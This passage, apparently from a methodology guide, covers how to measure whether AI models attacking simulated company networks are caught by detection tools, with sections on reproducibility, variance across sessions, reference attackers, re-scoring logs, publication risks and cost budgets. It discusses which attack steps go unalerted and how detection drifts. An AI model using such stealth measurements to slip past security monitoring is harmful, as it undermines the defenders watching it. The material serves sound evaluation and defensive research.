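*KheOps* (2023) reprints standard terms from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same measurement with the same set-up. Reproducibility means that a different team gets it with the original set-up, and replicability means that a different team gets it with a set-up it developed independently. The measurements only have to match to within a "stated precision", so two runs can differ, but the team has to say how much variation it expects. None of these terms refers specifically to re-scoring, which checks the analysis but can't show whether the attack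 would go the same way again.

| | Same team repeats the run | Another team rebuilds the range | Another team re-scores the telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stack | Yes, with the same versions and rules | Yes, but it has to get Windows from Microsoft | Yes, with the original rules or new ones |
| Commercial product | Only with whatever the vendor's cloud runs that day | Only with its own licence and a new tenant | Partly: it can study exported alerts but can't rerun the closed detection logic |
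| Released dataset | No | No | Yes, for whatever the dataset contains |

For commercial products, all of this also depends on whether the vendor's terms allow anyone to publish the results.

### Rebuilding a range from published files

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2026) explain how to repeat their tests of language models on GOAD. They give the exact revision of GOAD's code, list their hardware and software, and supply a prepared attacker machine. They couldn't supply prepared Windows machines because Microsoft's trial licences expire. During their testing, a database tool that GOAD needs also became unavailable, so they removed the step that downloads it. Specifying the revision hadn't prevented this because GOAD's scripts download the tool from Microsoft.

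SOCBED is a range designed mainly to produce repeatable logs. Uetz, Hemminghaus and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, introduced it in *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* (2021). It simulates a small company, including staff who browse the web and send email, and collects logs centrally. Scripts build the machines from scratch in three to five hours, and tests then check that they work.

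Two laboratories using SOCBED can still end up with different machines. Each user has to download Windows 10 by hand, calculate the file's checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) and enter it in the build script. This detects later changes to the file, but it doesn't confirm that two users have the same Windows version. According to SOCBED's instructions, other versions should work too.

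The attacker's machine has a similar problem because it runs Kali Linux, whose maintainers continually replace old packages with new ones. SOCBED's developers originally fixed the version of every package, but they stopped doing this for the attacker's machine because builds failed whenever Kali removed an old version. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of socbed* includes their advice to use one of Kali's fixed releases if reproducibility matters more than having current packages.

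Ranges made of containers are easier to copy. *NetSecBed* (2026) describes one that saves traffic captures and logs in a standard way so that users can compare runs. But it is aimed at services such as web servers and connected devices, so it can't replace a company's Windows network.

### Why identical files give different logs

Even if two laboratories manage to build identical machines, their logs can differ, because a network's behaviour also depends on timing, load and chance. A machine that starts slowly may miss its first scheduled task, or a sensor may start after the event it should have recorded.

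The SOCBED release notes list several such faults. Suricata occasionally crashed until the developers gave the router more memory. After such a crash, the run would have no more network alerts, and the attacker would look stealthier. A faulty name-lookup setting sometimes cut the whole network off from its simulated internet. Logs from one of the host sensors couldn't reach the central server until the developers added a missing firewall rule.

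Some fixes also changed the attack. In one release, the developers made a malware attack run with the current user's rights instead of the system's. The attack kept its name, but the logs would now show a different account, so a detection rule that checks the account might no longer match.

In FKIE-CAD's *SOCBED Example Dataset*, a Sigma rule for programs that add themselves to Windows' startup list matched Microsoft Defender adding its own notification icon. The alert probably came from before the attack, because the machine was still called "CLIENT" and SOCBED gives each client its final name during startup. The log collector also read the event four minutes after it happened. A team that started counting slightly later, or used a Windows version that adds the icon differently, would get one fewer alert from the same rules.

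The dataset has ten runs of about two hours each. FKIE-CAD also labelled a separate run with the same set-up, but it isn't an independent replication because it came from the institute that built SOCBED.

An evaluator with an open stack should fix and publish at least the following:

- The version of every operating system, sensor and rule converter, with checksums for the installers. Where licences allow, she should keep copies of the installers, because download links stop working.
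- The commit of each rule collection, which identifies one exact state of a public repository, plus any local changes.
- The configuration of each tool, including its memory, its firewall rules and the hosts it covers.
- The logging policy, meaning which events each host records and for how long the server keeps them. SOCBED's dataset includes both default and best-practice logging, so readers can see how much the choice matters.
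- The time source, the time zone, and the moment at which counting starts and stops. SOCBED's developers had to set the Windows clients' time zone explicitly to get their clocks to synchronise.
- The scripts for background activity, with the seed for any random choices, and evidence that the simulated staff were active. SOCBED gained a test for this only after its first release.

Keeping the same software version isn't enough to repeat a result if the software keeps downloading new data. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) tested vulnerability scanners, which look for known flaws in software packages, on two dates. For one type of package, the correct answers hadn't changed, but the open-source scanner Trivy went from missing ten flaws to missing none. The paper attributes this to a change in the tool or the data behind it. Evaluators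 with an open stack can avoid such changes by turning off automatic updates to rules and threat data until all the runs are finished.

### What to report about a cloud product

An evaluator using a cloud-managed product can export her policies and sometimes delay a sensor update. But she can't freeze the vendor's detection logic, and she can't restore the tenant to a saved state as she could a virtual machine.

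She can record the conditions of each run instead:

- the date and the start and end times
- the version of the sensor and of its detection data on every host
- a full export of the policies and exemptions
- the automation level, and which other parts of the product were connected
- the age of the tenant, and what kind of activity it had seen before
- everything she reset between runs, including anything she had to do by hand

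Readers can use this record to judge whether two results are comparable, although they can't rebuild the product from it. If the sensor version changed between the tests of models A and B, for instance, that change may explain part of any difference in the results.

Prinos and Brush automated some of this work by running seven checks in parallel before each experiment. An unreachable host or an expired login stopped the experiment, but leftover alerts and raised risk scores only produced warnings. Two of their baseline runs with the same settings had 111 and 991 autonomous blocks, so a stricter evaluator might also stop for those warnings. She should at least save the output of the checks with each run.

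They also recommend varying the conditions that the product's autonomous layer might respond to, such as the automation level, the exemptions and the account the attack starts from. Their own runs all used the same login details, and they suspect a different starting account might have changed the results.

### Why more runs on one day aren't enough

An AI agent would attack differently each time, even if the range and the product stayed the same. Happe and Cito ran one pair of OpenAI models six times on the same network with a two-hour limit. The models completed between 25 and 66 rounds per run.

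*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why such variation is hard to remove. If an agent makes L random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, the probability that two runs match completely is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 500 decisions, that is under 1%. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, helps only a little. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs outside cyber ranges and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points and still varied at temperature 0.

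Evaluators can reduce the effect of this randomness by averaging over many runs. Averaging runs from the same day doesn't help with product drift, because they all use the same version of the product.

Suppose an evaluator measures the share of attack steps that raise an alert. She holds S sessions on different days, each with R runs. The variance of her overall average is

```
variance of the mean = B/S + W/(S × R)
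```

where B is the variance between sessions, which includes product drift, and W is the variance between runs in the same session. As an illustration, suppose the sessions differ with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (B = 64) and the runs within a session with one of 12 (W = 144). The standard error, the square root of the variance of the mean, is then roughly how far her average is likely to be from the long-run value.

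| Sessions | Runs per session | Total runs | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 64 + 7.2 = 71.2 | 8.4 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 64 + 1.4 = 65.4 | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 12.8 + 7.2 = 20.0 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 6.4 + 7.2 = 13.6 | 3.7 points |

Running 100 attacks in one day instead of 20 barely reduces the error, but spreading the 20 over five days nearly halves it.

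A one-day series also hides the problem. An evaluator who calculated the standard error only from the scatter among her 20 runs would get √7.2, or 2.7 points, when the real figure is 8.4. With 100 runs she would get 1.2 points and be even more overconfident.

She needs several sessions to estimate B. Suppose the averages of five sessions with four runs each have a variance of 100. Run-to-run variation accounts for 144/4 = 36 of this, which leaves 64 for the differences between sessions. An estimate from five sessions is rough but much better than assuming B is zero.

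An open stack helps because keeping its versions fixed should make B smaller. If the sessions differed by only 2 points instead of 8, 20 runs on one day would have a standard error of 3.3 points, which is lower than that of ten sessions with the drifting product. B wouldn't fall to zero, because the company that hosts the attacking AI model can also change it.

The formula assumes that the sessions are random samples from a stable process. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as a fundamental assumption of testing that AI agents already make hard to meet. A major product update between sessions violates it. If the vendor releases one after the second of five sessions, the average of all five describes neither the old version nor the new one, so the evaluator should report the two periods separately.

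### Running the same reference attacker every time

An evaluator often has to compare models released months apart. Suppose she tests model A in March and model B in June, running each 20 times in its own single session. With the same numbers as before, the difference between them has a variance of 2 × 71.2 = 142.4 and a standard error of 11.9 points, so she could detect only a very large difference in stealth.

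A reference attacker, which makes the same attack in every session, can remove much of this error. Suppose she adds five runs of an attack script to each session, and the script's results have a standard deviation of 4 points. She then compares each model's result with the script's average in the same session. If drift affects the script and the models equally, it cancels out. The remaining variance is 2 × 7.2 + 2 × 16/5 = 20.8, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points.

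| Share of steps that raised an alert | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Reference script | 50% | 62% |
| Model A | 40% | Not tested |
| Model B | Not tested | 48% |

Between the two tests, the product became 12 points better at detecting the unchanged script. Model A's detection rate was 10 points below the script's, and model B's was 14 points below. Model B may therefore be the stealthier of the two, though the 4-point difference has a standard error of 4.6 and could easily be chance. Without the script for comparison, model B would look 8 points easier to detect than model A.

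Drift can affect the script and the models differently. An update that improves the detection of stolen passwords would raise the score of a script that steals passwords, but not the score of a model that uses another route. The vendor's cloud may also get better at detecting a script that attacks the same tenant every month. The evaluator could use two scripts with different routes, and run a third occasionally to check whether the product has adapted to the regular ones. She should also alternate the reference runs with the models' runs, so that leftover alerts don't affect only the runs that come last.

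An AI model can also serve as the reference if the evaluator can store a copy of it. Happe and Cito ran Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 on a rented server and could in principle run the same file years later. They used their other models through cloud services. One of these was a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a provider can withdraw a preview version at any time.

### Re-scoring stored runs

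Re-scoring avoids most of these problems because the attack has already happened. Happe and Cito released the logs of their runs and their analysis scripts, packaged so that anyone can repeat the analysis offline and without building GOAD. The logs contain the attacker's commands and the results, so readers can count the compromised accounts again. But they can't check which detection rules would have fired, because that requires telemetry from the defenders' sensors.

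For telemetry, evaluators also need labels showing which events belong to the attack. Landauer, Skopik and colleagues released labelled logs from eight simulated company networks, which they had attacked with scans, password cracking and other methods. Their testbed generates labelling rules along with each network, so nobody has to label events by hand, and readers can check why an event has its label.

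A result can depend heavily on the choice of labels and scoring method. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited detectors that link a host's programs, files and network connections in a graph and look for suspicious ones. They took 994 alarms that one detector, ThreaTrace, had raised on a public recording and scored them four ways.

| Labels | Only exact matches count | Matches within two links also earn credit |
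|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's (12,852 malicious items) | 0.7% correct | 93.8% correct |
| Those of another detector, Orthrus (46 malicious items) | 0.9% correct | 3.7% correct |

The alarms are the same in all four cells. With ThreaTrace's own labels, only seven of the 994 alarms were on a malicious item. The looser method credits malicious items near an alarm, so it counts 12,847 correct detections from the same 994 alarms. Moon and colleagues don't claim to know which labels are right. But a second team that downloads the alarms but not the labels and scoring code could easily get a result a hundred times lower and wrongly suspect the original data.

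The team also needs the recording of ordinary activity that was used to set the detector's threshold. Some detectors raise an alarm whenever a score exceeds the highest one from an attack-free calibration period. If harmless items behave the same during calibration and testing, the expected number of false alarms is N/(C + 1), where N is the number of harmless items in the test and C is the number in the calibration period. In a test with 100,000 harmless items, such a detector raises one false alarm on average if it was calibrated on 99,999 items, and 100 if it was calibrated on 999. When Moon and colleagues shrank the calibration data for one trained detector without retraining it, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

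Differences like these may explain why studies reach different conclusions about which detector is best. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, compares three careful studies of intrusion-detection algorithms, each of which ranked a different type first. Le thinks the evaluation designs explain the conflicting rankings better than the algorithms do.

The scorer can also change over time. Wang and colleagues released frozen snapshots so that every team starts from the same evidence, but three proprietary language models grade the responders' reports. If the developers change or withdraw those models, the same report may later get a different grade. Wang and colleagues' expert checklists limit this problem, and a team could measure it by regrading a few old reports whenever it adds new ones.

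### How much to publish

Publishing everything has a drawback when the attacker is an AI model. Like public detection rules, a public range's machine names, passwords and walkthroughs can end up in later models' training data. So can Happe and Cito's logs, which are on GitHub under a permissive licence and also contain the models' prompts. A future model trained on them might do better on GOAD without being a better attacker in general.

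Evaluators can check for this as they can with rules, by keeping a second range private and comparing a new model's progress on the two. The private range should have similar weaknesses and the same detection tools, but a different route to the goal. DreadGOAD's randomised names wouldn't be enough, because they leave every attack path unchanged. The private range stops being useful if its logs become public, so the evaluator may have to withhold the logs too.

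Logs can also help human attackers. The merged timeline that makes a monitored run useful to evaluators is probably the greatest risk, because it shows which steps succeeded without raising an alert, and possibly which product missed them. For GOAD the added risk is small, since its weaknesses are deliberate and already public. The risk would be much larger for a hardened range where a model found flaws that the software's makers hadn't yet fixed.

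For such a range, evaluators could publish each run's software versions, rules, policy exports, scoring code and results immediately. They could release the raw telemetry once the vendors had fixed any new flaws, but leave out the attack code, as Wang and colleagues did. Publishing a hash of the telemetry at the start would guard against later edits, as it does for private rules.

Another institute could still check results that have to stay confidential. The range's owner could give the institute access to the logs under an agreement, or run the institute's scoring code on the logs and return only the totals. The NCSC's review of Zero Energy is a limited precedent, because it examined the range's design. A review of detection claims needs to cover the telemetry and alerts from the runs.

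## What each choice costs

Extra runs, repeated sessions and stored telemetry all cost money, and licences are only one part of the bill. An evaluator also pays for servers that run sensors and store their records, for staff who install and tune the tools, for resetting the range after each run, and for the AI model that attacks it. For a campaign on several identical copies of a range, the total is roughly

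```
total = w × (B + r × R)  +  p × H × C × M  +  s × h × R  +  u × R
        staff               licences          servers       model
```

- **w** is the cost of an hour of staff time, **B** the hours needed to install and tune the tools, **r** the staff hours per run, and **R** the number of runs.
- **p** is the monthly licence price per host, **H** the number of hosts in each copy, **C** the number of copies, and **M** the number of months.
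- **s** is the hourly price of one copy's monitoring servers, and **h** the hours each run takes, including the reset.
- **u** is the cost of the model's usage per run.

The formula leaves out the range's own machines because they cost the same whichever tools monitor them. The number of copies affects only the licence cost. Twenty copies finish 100 runs much sooner than one copy would and use the same number of server hours, but 20 times as many hosts need a licence each month.

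### Licences for short-lived machines

If the range is like the eight-host one Prinos and Brush used, and its Linux machine counts as a server, each copy has seven servers and one workstation. Twenty copies then have 140 servers and 20 workstations.

CrowdStrike's *Tailored bundles to stop breaches* prices Falcon Enterprise at $19.99 per device a month or $184.99 a year. The two cheaper bundles don't include EDR, and the cheapest covers at most 100 devices. For 160 devices, Falcon Enterprise would cost $3,198 for one month or $29,598 for a year. The annual price is cheaper only for a campaign that lasts at least ten months.

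SentinelOne's *Pricing & Packages* lists an annual price of $179.99 per endpoint for 5 to 100 workstations, although the partners who sell the product set the final price. On Amazon's cloud marketplace, AWS's *SentinelOne Singularity Endpoint Complete for Security Hub Extended* lists a monthly price of $13 per workstation and $16.50 per server, with no fixed end date and no refunds. At those rates, the 160 hosts would cost $2,570 for a month.

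Microsoft's cheapest EDR licence would cover only one of this range's eight hosts, because the other seven are servers, which need separate licences. CostBench's *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint pricing verification* (2026) puts that licence, Plan 2, at $5.20 per user a month, which covers up to five devices. A reviewer on PeerSpot, a site for business software users, reports paying $15 a month per server for the larger of Microsoft's two server plans.

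Evaluators often destroy the machines after each run, and vendors differ in how they bill for this. Microsoft's *Common questions about Defender for Servers* explains that billing depends on a machine's power state. In Microsoft's own cloud, a machine shut down from inside Windows still incurs charges because it keeps its place on the physical host. The charges stop only when the builder also releases that place, which Microsoft calls deallocating.

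Microsoft also says it charges for server protection by the hour. If the reviewer's $15 monthly price converts evenly to an hourly rate, protecting a server costs about two cents an hour. A hundred 20-hour runs on seven servers each would then cost about $288, whether they used one copy of the network or 20.

With a monthly licence, how machines are reset can matter more than the price. A machine restored from a snapshot normally keeps its sensor's identity, while a rebuilt machine registers as a new device. Under AWS's listing, each running instance counts separately, but it is unclear how machines destroyed during the month are counted. If all 800 machines in 100 rebuilt ranges counted, the SentinelOne bill would rise from $2,570 to $12,850. A buyer should get the answer in writing before the first run.

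Free trials are of limited help. CrowdStrike's lasts 15 days and is built around antivirus. Microsoft's server trial lasts 30 days, and customers can't pause or extend it. Microsoft recommends watching a rule for 30 days, which would use up the whole trial before the first attack.

Using Defender to protect accounts as well as hosts costs more. Microsoft includes identity and email protection in Microsoft 365 E5, at $60 per user a month. Licensing five employees in each of the 20 copies would cost $6,000 a month. An evaluator should ask Microsoft whether simulated employees need licences.

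### Servers, storage and data charges

Open tools need servers that a cloud product's vendor would otherwise run. These are the published requirements for one server per copy:

| Tool | Processor cores | Memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Onion, evaluation install | 4 | 8 GB | 200 GB |
| Security Onion, standalone install | 4 | 24 GB | 200 GB |
| Wazuh, up to 25 hosts | 4 (virtual) | 8 GB | 50 GB for 90 days |

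Security Onion's *Hardware* calls its figures the bare minimum and suggests at least 32 GB of memory for monitoring even a little traffic. Users may want much more: for a small network with 34 devices, Van Hees (2024) sized a standalone server at 16 cores, 48 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage, which is ten times the minimum storage.

Wazuh says one server is usually enough for up to 100 hosts, so two could handle all 20 copies. But the copies have identical machine names, and an attacker who took over a shared server would reach other runs. A separate server for each copy is safer and makes resetting simpler.

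Wazuh's alerts take up far less space than raw network traffic. Its *Requirements* estimates 3.7 GB per server and 1.5 GB per workstation for 90 days of alerts, or about 27 GB for one copy. By Security Onion's arithmetic, recording the traffic on a link that averages 50 megabits per second takes 540 GB a day. At that rate, 100 runs of 20 hours would produce 45 TB. An eight-host range would probably generate much less, but an evaluator who wants to re-score old runs should measure the traffic of one run before deciding what to keep.

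Elastic can fall on either side of the budget, depending on whether the evaluator needs its paid protections.

Commercial SIEMs often charge by the gigabyte, so leaving machines on can cost more than the licences. If each host sends 1 GB of logs a day and the SIEM charges $5 per GB, running the hosts only during the 100 runs produces about 667 GB of logs and costs $3,333. Leaving all 160 hosts on for 30 days produces 4,800 GB and costs $24,000. Microsoft's larger server plan includes a free allowance for some types of data and charges extra above it.

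### A budget for 100 runs

The next budget covers 100 runs on 20 copies within one month, with SentinelOne as the commercial product and no commercial SIEM. Only the licence has a published price for this purpose. The model's cost comes from a different range, Zero Energy, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Input | Open stack | Commercial product | Both | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to install and tune | 160 | 80 | 240 | Assumed |
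| Staff hours per run | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | Assumed |
| Staff cost per hour | $100 | $100 | $100 | Assumed |
| Licences per copy, one month | $0 | $128.50 | $128.50 | AWS's listing |
| Monitoring servers per copy, per hour | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 | Assumed |
| Hours per run, with reset | 20 | 20 | 20 | Assumed |
| Model usage per run | $168 | $168 | $168 | Assumed equal to Zero Energy's median |

The budget allows more staff time per run for the commercial product because someone has to export its records and clear its alerts, partly by hand. For the combined option, it assumes that the time saved by tuning fewer open rules goes into merging the two sets of records.

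| Cost | Open stack | Commercial product | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and tuning | $16,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Staff time during the runs | $2,500 | $7,500 | $10,000 |
| Licences | $0 | $2,570 | $2,570 |
| Monitoring servers | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Model usage | $16,800 | $16,800 | $16,800 |
| **Total** | **$36,300** | **$34,870** | **$54,370** |

The commercial product is $1,430 cheaper than the open stack, which is less than the cost of two days of staff time. The open stack becomes the cheapest option if installing and tuning it takes less than about 146 hours instead of the assumed 160. Other changes can also reverse the order.

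| Change to the budget | Open stack | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36,300 | $34,870 |
| Open tools need only 80 hours | $28,300 | $34,870 |
| Open tools need 320 hours | $52,300 | $34,870 |
| CrowdStrike's monthly price replaces SentinelOne's | $36,300 | $35,498 |
| CrowdStrike's annual price replaces SentinelOne's | $36,300 | $61,898 |
| SentinelOne bills for every rebuilt machine | $36,300 | $45,150 |

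Switching between the two vendors' monthly prices barely matters, while an annual contract for a one-month campaign nearly doubles the commercial total.

Running both is the most expensive option in every version of this budget. If the open sensors only record and nobody tunes their rules, the 240 hours might fall to 160 and the total to $46,370. Licensing fewer copies would save less, because most of the extra cost is staff time spent setting up the second set of tools.

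### Whether free tools save money

Free licences save $2,570 in this budget, but the assumed extra hours of installation and tuning cost $8,000. That supports the usual warning that open-source tools move the cost from licences to staff. But the result depends on the assumed hours, and good staffing figures from users are hard to find.

Maintenance adds to those hours. Faults like the ones SOCBED's developers had to fix take time to trace, and moving to Wazuh 5 will require a fresh installation. An evaluator can postpone the move until a series of runs is finished.

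Commercial products also need staff time. One reviewer on AWS's SentinelOne listing praises the product for needing very little configuration, but another says new analysts need time to learn its search language and that harmless system processes sometimes trigger detections. A third reports that when he runs several commands on a machine, only the first raises an alert and the product just logs the others. An evaluator who counts alerts would have to search those logs too.

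It takes even longer to configure a product the way a careful company would. Prinos and Brush estimate that moving a Defender policy to blocking takes engineer-weeks and reversing it takes engineer-days. If each of three policies took one 40-hour week, the commercial total would rise by $12,000 and the open stack would be cheaper. An evaluator who accepts the default settings avoids this work but tests a less typical network.

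Open tools also become cheaper with reuse. If the evaluator repeats the 100 runs later with the same tools and no further tuning, the second campaign costs $20,300 with the open stack and $26,870 with the commercial product. The open stack is then cheaper over the two campaigns, unless maintaining it between them takes about 51 hours more than maintaining the commercial product. A second laboratory can save some of the tuning time if the first publishes its rules and settings.

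### Building the range and paying for the model

Designing a new range can cost far more than monitoring it. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. Assuming three full-time engineers at $100 an hour, the labour would have cost about $240,000. In the budget above, installing, licensing and operating both kinds of detection tool costs $37,570, less than a sixth of that.

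Starting from a tested reference design can shorten the work. AWS says a team used one to build, in less than three months, isolated networks that imitated a power grid for the exercise Cyber Fortress 2025. This is a vendor's account of a different kind of range, so the comparison is rough.

Another option is to rent a range. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios and can host many copies in parallel. Anyone who wants to measure detection would need to ask whether they can install their own sensors and keep the raw telemetry.

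The choice of attacking model can affect cost more than the choice of detection tools. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and cost $168. With the older GPT-6 Astra, it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Over 100 runs, the older model would cost $26,100 more, which exceeds the cost of adding a second kind of detection tool.

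Those medians describe successful attacks on a range where nobody responded to alerts. If a commercial product disables the account a model is using, the model might stop early and cost less, or spend hours trying other routes and cost more. The evaluator should therefore set a spending limit for each run and report how many runs reached it.

Attack time also varies with the attacker. Prinos and Brush report one to two hours for each NodeZero attack, and up to four hours for an experiment run. If each run took four hours instead of 20, the open stack's servers would cost $200 instead of $1,000. The cost of SentinelOne's monthly licences would not change.

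Evaluators can also save money by stopping early. AISI's open-source tool optstop continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Stopping after 60 runs instead of 100 would save $6,720 in model usage, more than twice the SentinelOne licence bill. But the stopping rule has to cover the detection rate as well as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its success rate could look settled long before evaluators knew how often it triggered an alert.
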